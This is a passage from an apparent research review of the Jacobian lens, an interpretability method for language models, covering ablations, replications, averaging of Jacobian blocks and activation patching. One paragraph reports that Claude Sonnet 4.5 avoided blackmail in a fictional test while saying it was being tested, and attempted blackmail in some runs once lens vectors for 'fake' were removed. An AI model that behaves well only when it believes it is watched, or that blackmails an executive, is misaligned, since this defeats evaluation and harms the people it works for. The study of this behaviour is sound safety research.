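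To find the attention heads that carry such content, they then selected the 1 percent of middle-layer heads that most strongly and faithfully copy lens vectors from one position to another. Removing these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54 to 9 percent. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. This is direct evidence that attention moves the injected information from the earlier message to the later answer. The selected heads mattered less for ordinary prediction, where removing them changed the most likely next token at 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

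Some tasks use the same information through a different path in the model. In tests on eight passages in various languages, swapping the name of the language changed Sonnet 4.5's answers to questions about the language in essentially every trial. For a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" also appeared in the lens readout during the continuation task, so a word can appear there without affecting the output.

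A broader ablation removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given text. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

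The same technique has been useful in safety testing. In a fictional scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested, and it attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the rate of such statements fell from 71 to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

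### Replications and criticism

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported a partial replication in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited reviews. Nanda and two collaborators built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their vectors were unusually long.

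The results for translation-like tasks and misspelled words replicated in both readouts and interventions. Swaps in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

The most informative discrepancy was on the two-step questions, where swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Qwen might therefore be combining a general "Frenchness" with a request for a capital city, without first identifying France. The difference in depth makes this explanation unlikely for Claude, but the replication can't rule it out for Qwen.

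Nanda also doubts that the blackmail result measures what the model believes. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write the word, and a model that hasn't written that the scenario is fake may act differently. Comparing the ablation with a run that only forbids words like "fake" in the output would help separate this effect from a change in belief.

The replication also found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. Pushing the states away from these directions made Qwen less likely to recognize puns or continue a rhyme, but doing so at any single position did not. The model may store the information at several positions, in which case changing only one would greatly understate the information's importance.

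A LessWrong post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports a clearer failure, in which the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Scoring by the rank of the correct answer may favour the logit lens, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the next token in Claude. But the post reports that the Jacobian lens did worse even on a task where the theory predicts it should do better. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, and how the effect depends on model size is an open question.

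### What averaging gains and discards

A block from one text reflects both the general meaning of a direction and its use in that text. Averaging over many texts suppresses the text-specific part, so one fixed matrix can be used to read any state. In Sonnet 4.5, ten texts were enough to build a lens that outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is a linear map trained to predict the model's output.

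The average is a single matrix with no index for source, target or lag, so it doesn't show which token affects which. A name that determines a pronoun 20 tokens later and a bracket that determines the next character both contribute to it. Effects that change sign between lags or texts can also cancel, and Ostrow and colleagues' coherence factors measure this cancellation.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, recovered some of the discarded information for Qwen3-8B by computing the squared norm of each block before averaging. A small share of token pairs accounted for most of the total squared norm, especially in later layers. The large blocks mainly linked a token to itself or a near neighbour, or involved a few positions that affected many targets or responded to many sources.

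They interpret the few prominent positions as places where the model handles important concepts, especially if the positions are stable across prompts. But a position that stands out in unrelated texts may do so because of its location rather than its content. Subtracting the average for each position, as Maiorca and colleagues did for marginal influence, would help separate these two effects.

Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from selected blocks and tested it on six tasks. The concept score counts the layer-position pairs at which a known intermediate concept appears among the top ten words. The next-token score is the average number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, that show the correct next token.

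| Blocks in the average | Concept score | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Largest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Token to itself only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Between different tokens only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the largest fifth of the blocks raised the concept score by 18 percent, so block size is a useful guide to which pairs carry readable information. The gain was large for multilingual prompts, but the score for two-step reasoning fell slightly. The score also doesn't penalize a lens for showing a concept where the model isn't using it. The last two rows show that blocks within one position carry most of the next-token information, but blocks between positions also contribute to reading concepts.

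The mathematics of the average also helps explain why the lens differs from a fitted linear map. Let $f(h)$ be the average later output given a middle state $h$ with covariance $\Sigma$. If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \operatorname{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

which is the slope of the best linear fit to $f$. Yan and colleagues conclude that the lens approximates the best linear prediction of future outputs. Nanda argues that the lens works well because it differs from a regression. A regression also captures what later layers will compute from a concept, whereas an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that computation.

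Both can be right if real states are far from Gaussian. Suppose a concept has strength 0 when absent and 1 when present, and a later unit switches on when the strength passes 0.5. A regression line through the two cases has a slope of 1, so regression would attribute the unit's output to the concept, but the derivative of that output with respect to the strength is zero in both cases.

In Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states both shrank towards the last layer, which may explain why early readouts are poor. Yan and colleagues' formula for the total error adds the squared Frobenius norm of $B$, the difference between the two slopes. The exact term is $\operatorname{tr}(B\Sigma B^\top)$, so their version is correct only if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix.

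### Jacobian size and the effect of a finite replacement

Activation patching is the standard way to measure the effect of a finite change inside a model. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy the state at one position and layer from the first run into the second, and record how the output changes. Attribution patching uses a derivative to approximate this change as $J_{ts}(x'_s - x_s)$ when $x'_s$ replaces $x_s$.

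The effect of a replacement depends on the replacement's direction as well as on the size of the block, so block size should predict the average effect of many different replacements better than the effect of any particular one.

Curvature adds a further error, which Gurnee and colleagues showed by mixing the embeddings of two tokens. They used 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and 16 pairs of countries. For each pair, A and B, they replaced the country's embedding with $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$ and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In early layers, the state at that position moved gradually from B to A. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed near B and then switched abruptly to A at an intermediate value of $\alpha$.

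In those layers, a derivative taken at either country would predict almost no movement towards the other, even though fully replacing one country with the other moves the state all the way. The experiment measured only the mixed token's own position, but later tokens attend to these states, so a threshold at that position can also distort the predicted effect on other positions.

Patching and the lens gave the same order for the steps of a calculation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, and patching had effects at the same depths. This supports using the lens as a guide to when a model computes something, but it doesn't test whether larger blocks mean larger effects between tokens.

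In the Gemma 7B experiment, Barbero and colleagues estimate the Jacobian's norm from how far the effect of replacing a word spreads, but they don't compute the norm, so they can't show how closely the two agree. In token-removal tests, Liu and colleagues found that gradient scores identify influential tokens far better than chance, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that small steps barely moved the output of a protein model. Together with the mixture experiment, these results make Jacobian size more credible for ranking sources than for estimating how much a replacement will change the output.

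A direct comparison on a small model would take about 35 seconds at the forward-pass speed that Liu and colleagues measured. Trying five replacements for each token in a 100-token text requires 501 forward passes, which give the real changes at all later positions. Researchers could then correlate these changes with the block norms and with the predictions $J_{ts}(x'_s - x_s)$. If the correlation with the predictions were much higher, the direction of the replacement would explain most of the norm's error. If both correlations were low, the cause would be curvature, which no summary of the Jacobian at the original text could correct.
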